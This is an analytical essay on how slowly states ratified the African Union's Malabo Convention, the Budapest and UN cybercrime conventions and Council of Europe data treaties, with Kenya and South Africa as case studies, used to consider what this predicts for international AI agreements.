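# What low ratification of cybercrime and data treaties predicts for AI agreements

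## How states become bound by a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, so its reach depends on which governments join and how long they take. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on artificial intelligence for signature, and there are proposals for further agreements that would limit or supervise the most capable systems. The closest precedents by subject are the treaties on cybercrime and personal data, some of which states have been slow to join. The African Union's 2014 treaty took almost nine years to collect 15 ratifications. A party is a state or organisation that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty had 81 parties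 by December 2025, according to the Council's *Benefits of acceding*.

### The treaties

The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, so it is usually called the Malabo Convention. The convention (African Union, 2014) covers electronic transactions, personal data, and cybersecurity together with cybercrime. Parties must pass laws in all three fields and create institutions, including a data protection authority. Only the African Union's 55 members may join.

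The Budapest Convention, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), requires its parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into computer systems, damaging data and computer fraud. Parties must also give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence and help one another with cases. Council of Europe members can join directly, as can the four non-member states that helped draft the convention (Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States). Other states can join only if they are invited.

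The UN Cybercrime Convention covers many of the same subjects and is open to every state. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Besides criminal investigation and cooperation between countries, it has chapters on prevention and technical assistance, according to the table of contents reproduced by the legal scholar Mehmet Bedii Kaya.

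The older treaty on personal data is Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981. Parties must write basic principles of fair data handling into their own law, and states outside Europe may join by invitation. A 2018 protocol updates the treaty, for example by adding a duty to report serious data breaches, and the updated version is called Convention 108+. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a party to Convention 108 does not automatically become a party to 108+.

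The AI Framework Convention is the newest of the Council of Europe treaties covered here. The organisation's members drafted it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, and states outside Europe may join. As CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out, parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to victims, and set up independent oversight. The treaty has wide exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research and development. For private companies, each party may either accept the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures to comply.

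A search for "Malabo" ratifications also turns up two treaties on other subjects. The African Union's *Decision on the Draft Legal Instruments* (2014) adopted the cyber convention and five other texts, two of which are each known as the "Malabo Protocol". One would turn the Pan-African Parliament, now an advisory body, into a full legislature, and it needs 28 ratifications. The other would give a planned African court jurisdiction over crimes such as genocide and corruption. According to Development and Cooperation's *The African Court*, it needs 15 ratifications, the same number as the cyber convention.

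These treaties are easy to confuse. The African Union's *The Kingdom of Morocco ratifies Pan-African Parliament Protocol* (2022) and the Pan-African Parliament's *Central African Republic ratifies the Malabo Protocol* both concern the parliament. Neither Morocco nor the Central African Republic had even signed the Malabo Convention by July 2024. Angola joined the convention in 2020 and later became the first state to ratify the court protocol, ten years after its adoption, according to a notice from the African Union (2024).

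### From an adopted text to a binding duty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) is a treaty that sets out the general rules for how states become bound by treaties. The process starts with adoption, when the negotiators settle the wording. All the states that drew up the text must agree to it, but at an international conference two-thirds of those voting is enough, unless they choose another rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

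A text can stall before or after it is put to a vote. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* lists a first draft in 2011, endorsement by ministers in 2012, an online petition against the convention in 2013 and a legal review in 2014, all before the vote. An African Union protocol on the right to a nationality had passed that stage but still had no ratifications in November 2026, according to *ACHPR89* (2026), a report from ISHR, a Geneva human rights organisation.

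The next step is signature by a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, or by someone with written authority from one of them. Signature alone binds the state under a few treaties, but most multilateral treaties use what the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls a "simple signature". This indicates that the government means to seek approval, and it creates no positive duties under the treaty. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

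Many governments sign a treaty without ratifying it, and there is generally no deadline for ratification. Benin signed the Malabo Convention in January 2015 but had not ratified it by July 2024, the date of a status list from the African Union (2024). The Gambia signed in 2022 and still had not ratified it in October 2025, when allAfrica's *Gambia* reported that the vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had appealed for more ratifications. Signing is a rather weak predictor of joining. On the 2024 list, 8 of the 21 signatories had joined, as had 8 of the 34 states that never signed.

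After signing a treaty, a government seeks approval for it at home. The constitution determines who has to agree, very often parliament, and an election, a crowded calendar or one unconvinced ministry can delay approval for years. In international law, ratification is the act by which the state formally consents to be bound. The word is also used for parliament's vote, but that vote is a domestic step, and a government can win it and then never ratify the treaty internationally.

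A state that did not sign a treaty can accede instead, a single step with the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. The UN Cybercrime Convention, for example, closes for signature on 31 December 2026, and states that have not signed by then will have to accede. But some treaties restrict accession. A state outside the Council of Europe can accede to the Budapest Convention only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties, and its invitation lapses after five years, as the Council of Europe's *Accession by States which are not member States* (2022) explains.

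A state may attach a reservation when it consents to a treaty. A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone, which helps a government whose parliament accepts all but one article. A treaty may forbid reservations or permit only certain ones. If it is silent, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Budapest Convention permits several reservations, including one that lets a party treat damaging data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. The Malabo Convention has no article on which reservations are acceptable, so the general rule applies. Reservations probably bring in states that would otherwise stay out, but they also mean that two parties to the same treaty may have accepted different obligations.

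The signed instrument counts only once the state has deposited it with the treaty's keeper, or depositary. This is the chairperson of the African Union Commission for the Malabo Convention and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe for the Budapest Convention. Depositing is usually a quick formality. Namibia and Rwanda each deposited their instruments a week after ratifying the Malabo Convention, though Cape Verde took nearly fifteen months. The Budapest Convention requires more work because, when it deposits its instrument, an acceding state must name the authorities that will handle requests from other parties. A country without such authorities must first create them or assign the job to someone.

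A treaty binds a state that has consented to it only once enough other states have also consented. Most treaties set a threshold for entry into force, which is 15 instruments for the Malabo Convention and 40 for the UN Cybercrime Convention. If the text sets no rule and the negotiating states agree on none, all of them must consent, so any one of them can block the treaty. Senegal deposited its instrument in August 2016, but the Malabo Convention did not bind it until about 8 June 2023, thirty days after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023). Until then, Senegal was a "contracting state" rather than a party. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, but it did not take effect until 1980.

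### Writing the treaty into domestic law

Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, and under the Vienna Convention a party cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to do so. This rule is important for cybercrime and data treaties because most of their provisions require parties to pass laws.

Countries differ in how a treaty takes effect in domestic law. In monist states, the constitution makes treaties part of domestic law directly. Senegal's, for example, ranks a properly ratified treaty above ordinary statutes once it is published. Dualist states require legislation first. Under section 12 of Nigeria's 1999 constitution, a treaty has the force of law only so far as the National Assembly has enacted it. A careful dualist government will pass its statute before it ratifies, since otherwise it could be in breach from the day the treaty binds it. Because this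 slow work comes before ratification, one might expect monist states to join sooner.

The difference between monist and dualist states is smaller for these treaties, because both kinds of state need a statute before they can prosecute. The Malabo Convention requires parties to take "the necessary legislative and/or regulatory measures" to create crimes and provide penalties. Prosecutors in Senegal, as in Nigeria, cannot charge anyone under that provision alone. A monist state can more easily join first and legislate afterwards, in which case the missing law appears in the record as a failure to comply. In a dualist state, the missing law would more likely appear as late ratification or no ratification.

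The Budapest Convention's accession process encourages both kinds of state to legislate early. The Council of Europe lists four steps to accession, and the first is to have a law, or at least a draft law, showing that the country has implemented the treaty's provisions or is likely to. The Malabo Convention has no comparable check. A member state joins under its own constitutional procedures and becomes obliged to legislate once it is a party.

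### Members, speed and compliance

A treaty's record therefore contains at least three different quantities, and people often quote one as if it were another. The number of parties on a given date means little without the number of states that could have joined. Fifteen parties is a much larger share of the 55 eligible African states than of all the world's states. The speed at which states join also depends on the period measured. The Budapest Convention came into force less than three years after it opened, which is quick, but it was still gaining members more than two decades later.

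Compliance, meaning whether states do what the treaty requires, is separate from both. By December 2025, according to the Council of Europe, 164 states had used the Budapest Convention as a guide or source for their own laws. The convention had 81 parties, so at least 83 of those states had borrowed from it without joining. The Council promotes the convention, and a state can use a text as a source without obeying it, so the figure does not measure compliance. Still, a list of parties misses a large part of the treaty's influence. A government can also join the treaty but leave its police without the training or powers to do anything new.

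Entry conditions also make the treaties harder to compare. States are asked for a draft law before they join the Budapest Convention, so some parties were already doing much of what it requires, and not all of their compliance is due to membership. We would therefore learn different amounts about national laws from equal numbers of parties to the Budapest and Malabo Conventions. The number of parties to an AI treaty could likewise be a poor guide to its effect, since a treaty with few parties might shape laws in many countries that haven't joined, and one with many might change very little.

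One treaty's participation record is evidence about another's only if the same causes apply to both. All treaties go through roughly the same steps, so delays caused by full parliamentary calendars or understaffed ministries should recur whatever the subject, but delays caused by what a particular treaty demands should recur only where another treaty demands something similar. A government that balks at sharing electronic evidence with foreign police may have no objection to risk assessments for AI systems, and it may object far more strongly to a limit on its own most capable models. A count of parties alone doesn't show how much of the slow record on cybercrime and data comes from treaty-making in general and how much from those treaties in particular.

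## How fast states joined the cybercrime and data treaties

Since it opened in 2001, the Budapest Convention has gained a little over three parties a year, about twice the pace of the Malabo Convention. The table compares both with the UN Cybercrime Convention and the Council of Europe's two data protection treaties. The last column is the number of parties divided by the years between the opening date and the date of the count. For treaties not yet in force, "parties" means states that have ratified or acceded.

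| Treaty | Opened | Threshold | Entry into force | Signatures | Parties | Parties per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | 27 June 2014 (adoption) | 15 | 8 June 2023, after 8 years 11 months | 21 | 16 (July 2024) | 1.6 |
| Budapest Convention | 23 November 2001 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | 1 July 2004, after 2 years 7 months | 50 | 82 (June 2026) | 3.3 |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 25 October 2025 | 40 | Not in force | 96 | 3 (December 2026) | 2.7 |
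| Convention 108 | 28 January 1981 | 5 Council of Europe members | 1 October 1985, after 4 years 8 months | 47 | 55 (early 2025) | 1.3 |
| Convention 108+ | 10 October 2018 | All parties to Convention 108, or 38 from October 2023 | Not in force by early 2025 | More than 40 | Just over 30 (early 2025) | About 5 |

The Malabo counts come from the African Union's July 2024 status list, and the treaty's date of entry into force comes from EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. The number of parties to Budapest comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The UN figures come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

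Time to entry into force is a poor measure of states' enthusiasm for a treaty because it depends on how many ratifications the drafters required. Budapest needed five and Malabo needed fifteen. Malabo took more than three times as long as Budapest to enter into force, but only about twice as long to reach five ratifications. Budapest had its first five in less than two years and seven months, while Malabo's fifth came from Ghana in June 2019, almost five years after adoption.

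Convention 108+ gained more ratifications per year than any other treaty in the table. Nearly all the states that ratified it were already bound by the older Convention 108, so ratifying was a smaller step. It still had not taken effect by early 2025, because it needed ratification by every party to Convention 108 or, after five years, by 38 of them.

Averages over a treaty's whole life also make older treaties look slower to gain parties. Convention 108 averaged only 1.3 parties a year, mostly because every member of the Council of Europe had joined by 2016, and after that only states from elsewhere could join. Eight such states had joined by early 2025, five of them African.

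### Malabo's slow start

No state joined the Malabo Convention in its first two years. Senegal deposited its instrument in August 2016, and Mauritius followed in March 2018. Two or three states deposited theirs each year from 2018 to 2022, and two more in the spring of 2023 brought the convention to the threshold for entry into force.

Signatures came earlier, often in batches. Sierra Leone, São Tomé and Príncipe and Zambia all signed the Malabo Convention on 29 January 2016, just before an African Union summit. Ghana's president signed it at another summit in July 2017, along with seven other African Union treaties, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Signing eight treaties at once is weak evidence that a government has a plan for any one of them, though Ghana did join the Malabo Convention 23 months later.

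The eight signatories that later joined took a median of nearly four years. Rwanda took seven months, while Mauritania and São Tomé each took more than eight years. A state that signed in 2015 or 2016 but has not joined may therefore still do so, although by July 2024 more than eight years had passed since Benin, Chad, Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone signed, and none of them had joined.

States did not join faster after the treaty entered into force. São Tomé's deposit in February 2024 is the only one on the list after June 2023, and the country had completed ratification at home by September 2023. There was somewhat more activity in signatures, with five of the 21 dating from February 2023 to January 2024. These include the signatures of Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies. At the median delay, these signatories would deposit their instruments around 2027.

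The total may have grown since. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification in the Sahel and West Africa, puts it at 20 states "as of 2026", but doesn't name them or cite a list. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October 2025. No calendar year on the official list has more than three deposits, so four within about a year would be a record for the convention. That could have happened, given the recent signatures. Or the higher figure may include states whose parliaments have approved the treaty but whose governments have deposited nothing. Because 20 is unconfirmed, 16 is the figure to use until the African Union publishes a newer list.

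### Budapest's steady growth

The Budapest Convention has grown steadily, gaining between 2.7 and 3.8 parties a year in each of the periods counted here. Counting the names in the Council of Europe's *Milestones* gives 11 parties by the end of 2005, 30 by 2010, 47 by 2015 and 66 by 2021. The timeline omits Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria, which joined after 2021. Adding those two and Papua New Guinea, which acceded on 6 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026), to the later parties it lists brings the total to 82.

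States joined the convention at an even rate, but the mix of states joining changed. By the end of 2010, 29 of the Council of Europe's 46 current members had joined, along with one outside state, the United States. By 2021 every member except Ireland had joined. As fewer members were left to join, more of the new parties came from outside the organisation. There were 8 outside parties by 2015, 21 by 2021 and 37 by May 2026, including all 16 states that joined after 2021. Within a few years, the convention was no longer the European treaty with one American exception that a forecaster could reasonably have seen in 2010.

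Perhaps the fairest way to compare the Budapest and Malabo conventions is by uptake within the regional organisation that created each one, since each treaty was first offered to that organisation's members. About nine years after each treaty opened, 63% of the Council of Europe's members had joined Budapest, compared with 27% of the African Union's members for Malabo. The treaties themselves can't explain the whole gap, because the two memberships also differ in wealth and in how much cybercrime law they already had.

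Budapest's share is lower outside the Council of Europe, where 37 of 147 UN members, or a quarter, have joined. Malabo's 16 parties are 29% of the states that may join it. The comparison is a little unfair to Budapest, because most states outside the Council can join only by invitation, but it shows that Malabo's share is not unusually low for a cybercrime treaty outside Europe.

States that obtain an invitation to join the Budapest Convention have tended to join. In August 2016 Mauritius was the only African party, and Ghana, Morocco and Senegal held invitations, according to a technical report from the Council of Europe. All three have since joined. South Africa had already signed by then but still has not ratified, which is unusual, since 48 of the convention's 50 signatories have ratified, compared with 8 of 21 for the Malabo Convention. However, states have had twice as long to ratify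 Budapest, and most of its signatories are members of the Council of Europe, which wrote it.

Thirteen states, including Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles, held invitations to join the Budapest Convention in June 2026. If states keep joining at the past rate, about thirteen more will have joined by 2030, when the last of the invitations with an expiry date lapse.

### African states in both treaties

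The number of African states party to the Budapest Convention rose from six in early 2023 to 13 by mid-2025. The first six were Cape Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria and Senegal. Cameroon joined in December 2023; Tunisia, Sierra Leone, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2024; and Rwanda and São Tomé in the first half of 2025. In the same period, the Malabo Convention gained one party after it came into force. Benin, Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Tunisia had signed Malabo years earlier, but they joined Budapest without ratifying Malabo.

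This burst lasted about eighteen months. The two states that joined Budapest between June 2025 and June 2026, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea, are not African, so it would be rash to assume the trend will continue. Malabo also still has more African parties than Budapest, 16 to 13, even though it is a much newer treaty.

The membership lists offer little evidence that African governments generally choose between the Malabo and Budapest conventions, or that Budapest has been drawing members away from Malabo. The table below sorts the African Union's 55 members by whether they had joined Malabo by July 2024 and Budapest by June 2026.

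| | In Budapest | Not in Budapest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Malabo | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not in Malabo | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| Total | 13 | 42 | 55 |

Of the Malabo parties, 44% are also in Budapest. Of the other African states, 15% are. If the two memberships had nothing to do with each other, about four states would be in both, and an overlap of seven or more would turn up by chance roughly 3% of the time. (That is the one-sided result of Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small tables like this one.)

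The link is stronger when signatures are counted too. Of the 13 African states in the Budapest Convention, all but Morocco have at least signed the Malabo Convention. Of the 29 states that have signed or joined Malabo, 12 are in Budapest, compared with 1 of the 26 that have done neither. Governments that engage with one cybercrime treaty seem to engage with the other.

So the Budapest and Malabo conventions do not look like straightforward substitutes. If joining one usually removed the reason to join the other, fewer states would have joined both than chance predicts, but more have. The two could still compete in particular states, since a government with time for only one may well put Budapest first. The four states that joined Budapest in 2023 and 2024 without ratifying Malabo could be examples.

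The association does not show why the memberships overlap. Joining one treaty might make it easier to join the other, because the same cybercrime statute serves for both. But neither treaty has regularly come first: Senegal, Rwanda, Côte d'Ivoire and São Tomé joined Malabo before Budapest, while Mauritius, Ghana and Cape Verde joined Budapest before Malabo. Something else could produce both memberships, such as a capable justice ministry, a serious problem with online fraud, foreign help with drafting, or a government that ratifies treaties readily. The table also does not show what would happen if a state that has avoided both treaties were pressured into joining one.

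The numbers are also small. If two of the seven states in both treaties had stayed out of Malabo, 36% of Malabo parties and 20% of other states would belong to Budapest, a gap that chance could easily produce. The total of 20 Malabo parties is unconfirmed, and four of them are missing from these figures. If all four belonged to Budapest, the shares would be 55% and 6%; if none did, they would be 35% and 17%. Malabo parties have the higher share in both cases, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

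### Malabo and other African Union treaties

The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, which looks slow beside the Budapest Convention. Comparing it with other African Union treaties helps show how much of the delay is related to cybercrime or data. In July 2025, 25 of the organisation's 65 adopted treaties, more than a third, were not in force, according to the African Union's *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025). Some of the 25 were only a year or two old and may still enter into force, while others were adopted decades ago.

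Malabo compares less well with the treaties that did enter into force. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* gives a clear date of entry into force for 16 treaties adopted since 2000, excluding statutes that took effect at once. The median wait was just over three years. The conventions on corruption and on internally displaced people and the African Youth Charter each took about that long. A charter on statistics took six years, and only a revised convention on nature conservation, at thirteen years, took longer than Malabo. (The table gives that convention's adoption year as 2013, but the assembly adopted it in 2003.) The median makes the African Union look faster than it is, because it leaves out every treaty that never took effect, as well as a few, including Malabo, that did but have no date in the table.

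The other five texts that the summit adopted on 27 June 2014 make a better control group, because they had the same starting date and faced the same parliaments. A charter on decentralisation and local government came into force in January 2019, after four and a half years. The African Union's table gives no date of entry into force for the other four: the two Malabo Protocols, a protocol to create an African Monetary Fund, and the Niamey Convention on cross-border cooperation. A missing date is weak evidence on its own, since the table also lacks one for the Malabo Convention, which is in force. But the Malabo Protocol on the African court is surely not in force, because it needs 15 ratifications and received the first only in 2024.

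On this evidence, the Malabo cyber convention ranked second of the six treaties. It is hard to attribute most of the delay to its subject, because treaties on a monetary fund and on border cooperation seem to have done worse. But six treaties is a very small group, and some, such as the protocol on the Pan-African Parliament, require more of states than Malabo does.

African governments have ratified other treaties much faster than Malabo. They adopted the agreement establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area on 21 March 2018, and it entered into force about 14 months later, in May 2019, even though it needed 22 ratifications and Malabo needed only 15. The prospect of better access to neighbouring markets gave them a commercial reason to hurry. The February 2019 treaty founding the African Medicines Agency had 31 ratifications after seven years (ENA, *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States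 to Ratify Treaty*, 2026), whereas Malabo had ten at the same age.

The protocol on the right to a nationality, adopted in February 2024, had no signatures or ratifications after two years, according to SONNA, Somalia's national news agency. The Malabo Convention also had no ratifications two years after its adoption, but eight states had signed it.

The wait for African Union treaties therefore ranges from 14 months to never, even though the same 55 governments handle all of them under broadly the same procedures. Slow parliaments and understaffed ministries can explain why the typical wait runs to years, but not why one treaty gets 22 ratifications in just over a year and another gets none in two. How much governments want a particular treaty must account for a good part of that difference. Malabo was slower than most treaties that succeed but is ahead of many that haven't, which suggests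 mild interest more than active resistance.

### Signatures and ratifications of the UN convention

Measured by signatures, the UN Cybercrime Convention had the fastest start of any treaty in the table. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records 72 signatures from the two opening days in Hanoi. Of these, 21 came from African Union members, as many as had signed the Malabo Convention in ten years.

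Signing then slowed for most of a year and picked up again in September 2026. *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, the United Nations depositary's record, lists 79 signatories as of July. Thirteen more states, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands, signed between 22 and 25 September, when leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The total reached 95, and by 4 December it was 96, according to Propp. Two-thirds of the European Union's member states had signed by then, but the United States had not.

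Only three states had ratified: Qatar in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in the same week of April. All three attached reservations and refused to let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. None of the 25 African signatories had ratified. The European Union has signed as an organisation, but its ratification would not count towards the 40 on top of its members' ratifications.

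The number of ratifications may soon rise, though more slowly than news reports suggest. On 8 December, РАПСИ's *Казахстан ратифицировал Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, counted 97 signatures after Bolivia's and described Kazakhstan as the fourth state to ratify. Kazakhstan's president had signed a domestic ratification law, but the article mentions no deposit with the United Nations, so the count toward the threshold remains three. Russia, which first proposed the convention, had not ratified it either. Its government planned to send the text to parliament by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

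It is too early to conclude from three ratifications and 96 signatures that interest has collapsed. All three ratifying states signed on the opening day, so 3 of the first 72 signatories, or about 4%, had ratified some thirteen months later. Malabo's rate at the same point after signature was nearly identical, at 1 of 21, or about 5%. Very few governments get a treaty of this kind through their ministries and parliament in a year.

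Signing the UN convention also seems to be a weaker sign of commitment than membership of the older treaties. Half of Malabo's parties have signed it, but so have 17 of the 39 African states outside Malabo (44%). Thirteen of the UN convention's African signatories have never signed or joined Malabo. The list of UN signatories does not show the clear split between engaged and absent governments seen in the Malabo and Budapest lists, as one would expect if signing at a large ceremony requires little of a government.

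The UN convention needs 37 more instruments and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth is deposited. At the present rate of 2.7 a year, that deposit would come around 2040, but three instruments are far too few to establish a rate. The Malabo Convention's signatories are a slightly better guide. Of the 14 that had signed at least three years before the July 2024 list, four had deposited within three years of signing. If the same proportion of the UN convention's signatories did so, it would have about 27 parties by late 2029, three years after the most recent signatures, which is still short of 40. The Budapest Convention took more than nine years to reach 40 parties.

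The UN's convention on organised crime is a more hopeful precedent. It opened in December 2000, also needed 40 ratifications, and reached them in under three years. But it had 147 signatories to draw on, about 50% more than the cybercrime convention has. The cybercrime convention could still enter into force early, but roughly a dozen or more states would have to deposit ratifications each year, and none did between mid-April and early December 2026.

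## The capacity to ratify and carry out a treaty

A government may want to join a treaty but lack the staff, laws or money to do so. This is a common explanation for Malabo's slow start, but capacity does not by itself explain which states joined. An analysis from the University of Oxford, written when the convention had 15 parties, cited the absence of Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa as a sign that African countries lacked the capacity to implement it. Yet those four have some of the largest administrations in Africa, and the next state to join was São Tomé and Príncipe, which has fewer than 250,000 people.

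A state needs the capacity to process a ratification, write the required laws and run the required institutions. It can have any one of these capacities without the others.

Processing a ratification requires a few skilled people more than a large budget. Officials translate the text, check it against existing law, write a memorandum for cabinet and parliament, and send the signed instrument to the depositary. The process can stall even at this last step. The African Union's expert committee on children's rights (ACERWC, 2026) reported that Somalia had ratified the African Children's Charter at home but had not deposited the instrument, so Somalia was still not a party.

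Writing the laws is harder, especially those that give powers to investigators. By December 2025, 134 of the UN's 193 members had criminalized most of the offences in the Budapest Convention, but only 104 had adopted most of its investigative powers, according to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026). In many countries, draft laws stall for years or are abandoned. Some countries pass a law but never issue the regulations needed to apply it.

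Institutions such as the data protection authorities required by the Malabo Convention cost money every year. The Budapest Convention requires a contact point that foreign police can reach at any hour, such as when they need data preserved before someone deletes it. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time officers, before leave or sickness, although a small country could probably manage with officers on call. Investigators and prosecutors also need training. The Council of Europe notes that some governments are wary of adopting laws their authorities could not apply, so a shortage of trained staff can also delay legislation.

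### The obstacles that African ministers list

The African Union has a committee of ministers that studies why its treaties stall. The committee's report after a meeting on 10 July 2025 listed several persistent obstacles: limited engagement with stakeholders, a lack of translations, outdated treaties and insufficient technical capacity. It also described the African Union Commission's responses, such as publishing a compendium of treaties and holding high-level dialogues.

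Only some of these obstacles are about capacity. A parliament can't debate a text that hasn't been translated, and "technical capacity" could mean any of the three kinds. But a capable government can also stay out of a treaty because it is outdated. The compendium and the dialogues might draw more attention to a treaty, but they don't add lawyers to a ministry's staff.

The ministers were also describing their own governments, and a shortage of experts is easier to admit than a lack of interest. In The EastAfrican's *Non-ratification of AU treaties slows down Africa flagship projects' implementation* (2023), African Union officials put more weight on politics. One said that some governments hold back because of a "national political agenda" that the Commission cannot explain. The AU's legal counsel credited a campaign by heads of state for the near-universal ratification of the free trade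 agreement and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Presidents who take up a treaty don't add staff, but they can get existing staff to work on it first.

### Kenya and its two cybercrime treaties

Kenya's Cabinet approved accession to the Malabo Convention in 2025, about eleven years after the African Union adopted it. The country's data protection regulator then consulted ministries, county governments, companies and the public (ODPC, *Kenya Undertakes Stakeholder Consultations on Accession to the Malabo Convention*). The consultation ran from 18 September to 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Kenya*). Almost a year later, the National Assembly had not yet approved the treaty (Naliaka, 2026, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*).

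Nearly nine months after the consultation closed, Kenya's government does not seem to have submitted Malabo to the National Assembly, so the delay is apparently not due to a slow parliament. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Sessional Papers/Treaties/Protocols Tracker 2026* (2026) gives the status of the treaties before the Assembly on 2 July 2026, and Malabo is not on the list.

The Assembly is fairly quick once it has a treaty. The tracker shows 29 treaties and treaty amendments that the government has tabled since November 2022 and members have adopted. The median time from tabling to the final vote was about five and a half months. An agreement on biodiversity in the high seas took 37 days, and four defence agreements took seven or eight weeks each. The slowest, a convention on tax avoidance, took just over a year. These figures somewhat understate how long the Assembly takes because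 they leave out ten treaties still before it, including the protocol on the Pan-African Parliament, which the government tabled in August 2023. Even so, a few months in parliament is a small part of a delay of more than eleven years.

In Kenya, the Budapest Convention has overtaken the Malabo Convention, even though Malabo had Cabinet approval at least four months earlier. The Cabinet approved accession to Budapest on 12 February 2026, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to share cybercrime information with 76 nations*, and the government tabled the treaty on 2 July. (Capital FM's *Kenya moves to join global cybercrime treaty as Parliament seeks public views* (2026) gives the tabling date as 2 June, but officials were still reviewing the results of an earlier public consultation in mid-June, so the Assembly's date of 2 July is more likely.) The Assembly then invited comments until 11 September.

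The same civil service and parliament handle both treaties, so general administrative weakness cannot explain the difference. Their different sponsors may explain it. The data protection regulator ran the Malabo consultation, while the senior official for internal security chaired the review of the Budapest consultation, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya moves closer to joining global cybercrime treaty after public review* (2026). A security ministry probably has more influence over the parliamentary timetable than a regulator. Kenya's invitation to join Budapest also expires in October 2029, according to the Council of Europe, whereas Malabo has no deadline.

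Another reason, according to experts cited by Naliaka, is a widespread belief that Kenya's own laws are already more modern or robust than Malabo. Kenya has a cybercrime statute and a 2019 data protection act, and it can join Budapest without amending its constitution. In June 2026 its parliament also approved a National Cybersecurity Agency to coordinate the protection of critical systems, according to Capital FM's *Parliament approves new agency to combat cybercrime* (2026). Kenya's ability to write its own laws has therefore given some Kenyans a reason to think Malabo is unnecessary.

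Kenya is weaker at paying for its institutions. The same experts want the data protection regulator to keep a share of the fines and registration fees it collects, so it depends less on the treasury. People who commented on Budapest raised concerns about "institutional preparedness", privacy and sovereignty. The government plans to attach a declaration to its accession, partly to avoid overburdening law enforcement officers. These problems could limit what Kenya does as a party to either treaty, but they haven't stopped it from pursuing Budapest.

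### South Africa's refusal

South Africa has signed the Malabo and Budapest conventions but has not ratified either. It signed Malabo too recently for the delay to mean much. The delay on Budapest is more revealing because South Africa helped draft that convention and signed it in 2001, on the day it opened for signature.

South Africa's justice minister asked parliament to approve ratification in February 2011 and withdrew the request in October 2012, according to a parliamentary record on the monitoring site People's Assembly. In a later reply, also on People's Assembly, the government said it had originally stayed out because the country's cybercrime policy did not match the convention. Both houses had passed a Cybercrimes Bill by the time of the reply, but the government said it still would not ratify "as a matter of principle", because South Africa would have little influence over the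 treaty. It said all government departments held this position.

This case is close to a natural test of whether a lack of capacity explains non-ratification. The country originally did not ratify because of a gap in its domestic policy. Parliament then passed a detailed law, the Cybercrimes Act of 2020, which added to a 2002 statute that already covered some of the same crimes (Council of Europe, *Cybercrime policies/strategies*). The country still did not ratify, so a lack of capacity was at most part of the explanation.

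The complaint about influence is disputable. According to the reply, states outside the European Union may only make written submissions, which the Council of Europe considers in their absence. But the Council is not an EU body, and it counts every party, signatory and invited state as a member or observer of the committee that oversees the convention. Even so, a government can act on a mistaken or exaggerated grievance, and extra staff or training would not have removed this one.

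South Africa has signed the UN Cybercrime Convention and begun the legal steps towards ratifying it, according to a speech by the justice minister published by the South African Government. This shows that the country is not opposed to cybercrime treaties in general, and its administration can presumably prepare others for parliament.

### Incapacity, unwillingness and vetoes

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known academic case for the importance of capacity. They argued that states generally mean to keep their treaty commitments, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it each time, and most feel some obligation to obey. When a state falls short, the cause is more often unclear wording, limited capacity, or the time a new policy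 takes to have an effect than deliberate cheating.

Chayes and Chayes used the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as one of their examples. In its early years, many developing countries failed to report the data it required, and most of them could not have reported it without technical help. Chayes and Chayes concluded that treaty bodies should respond to such failures mainly with assistance and discussion, since punishing a government does not give it the missing expertise.

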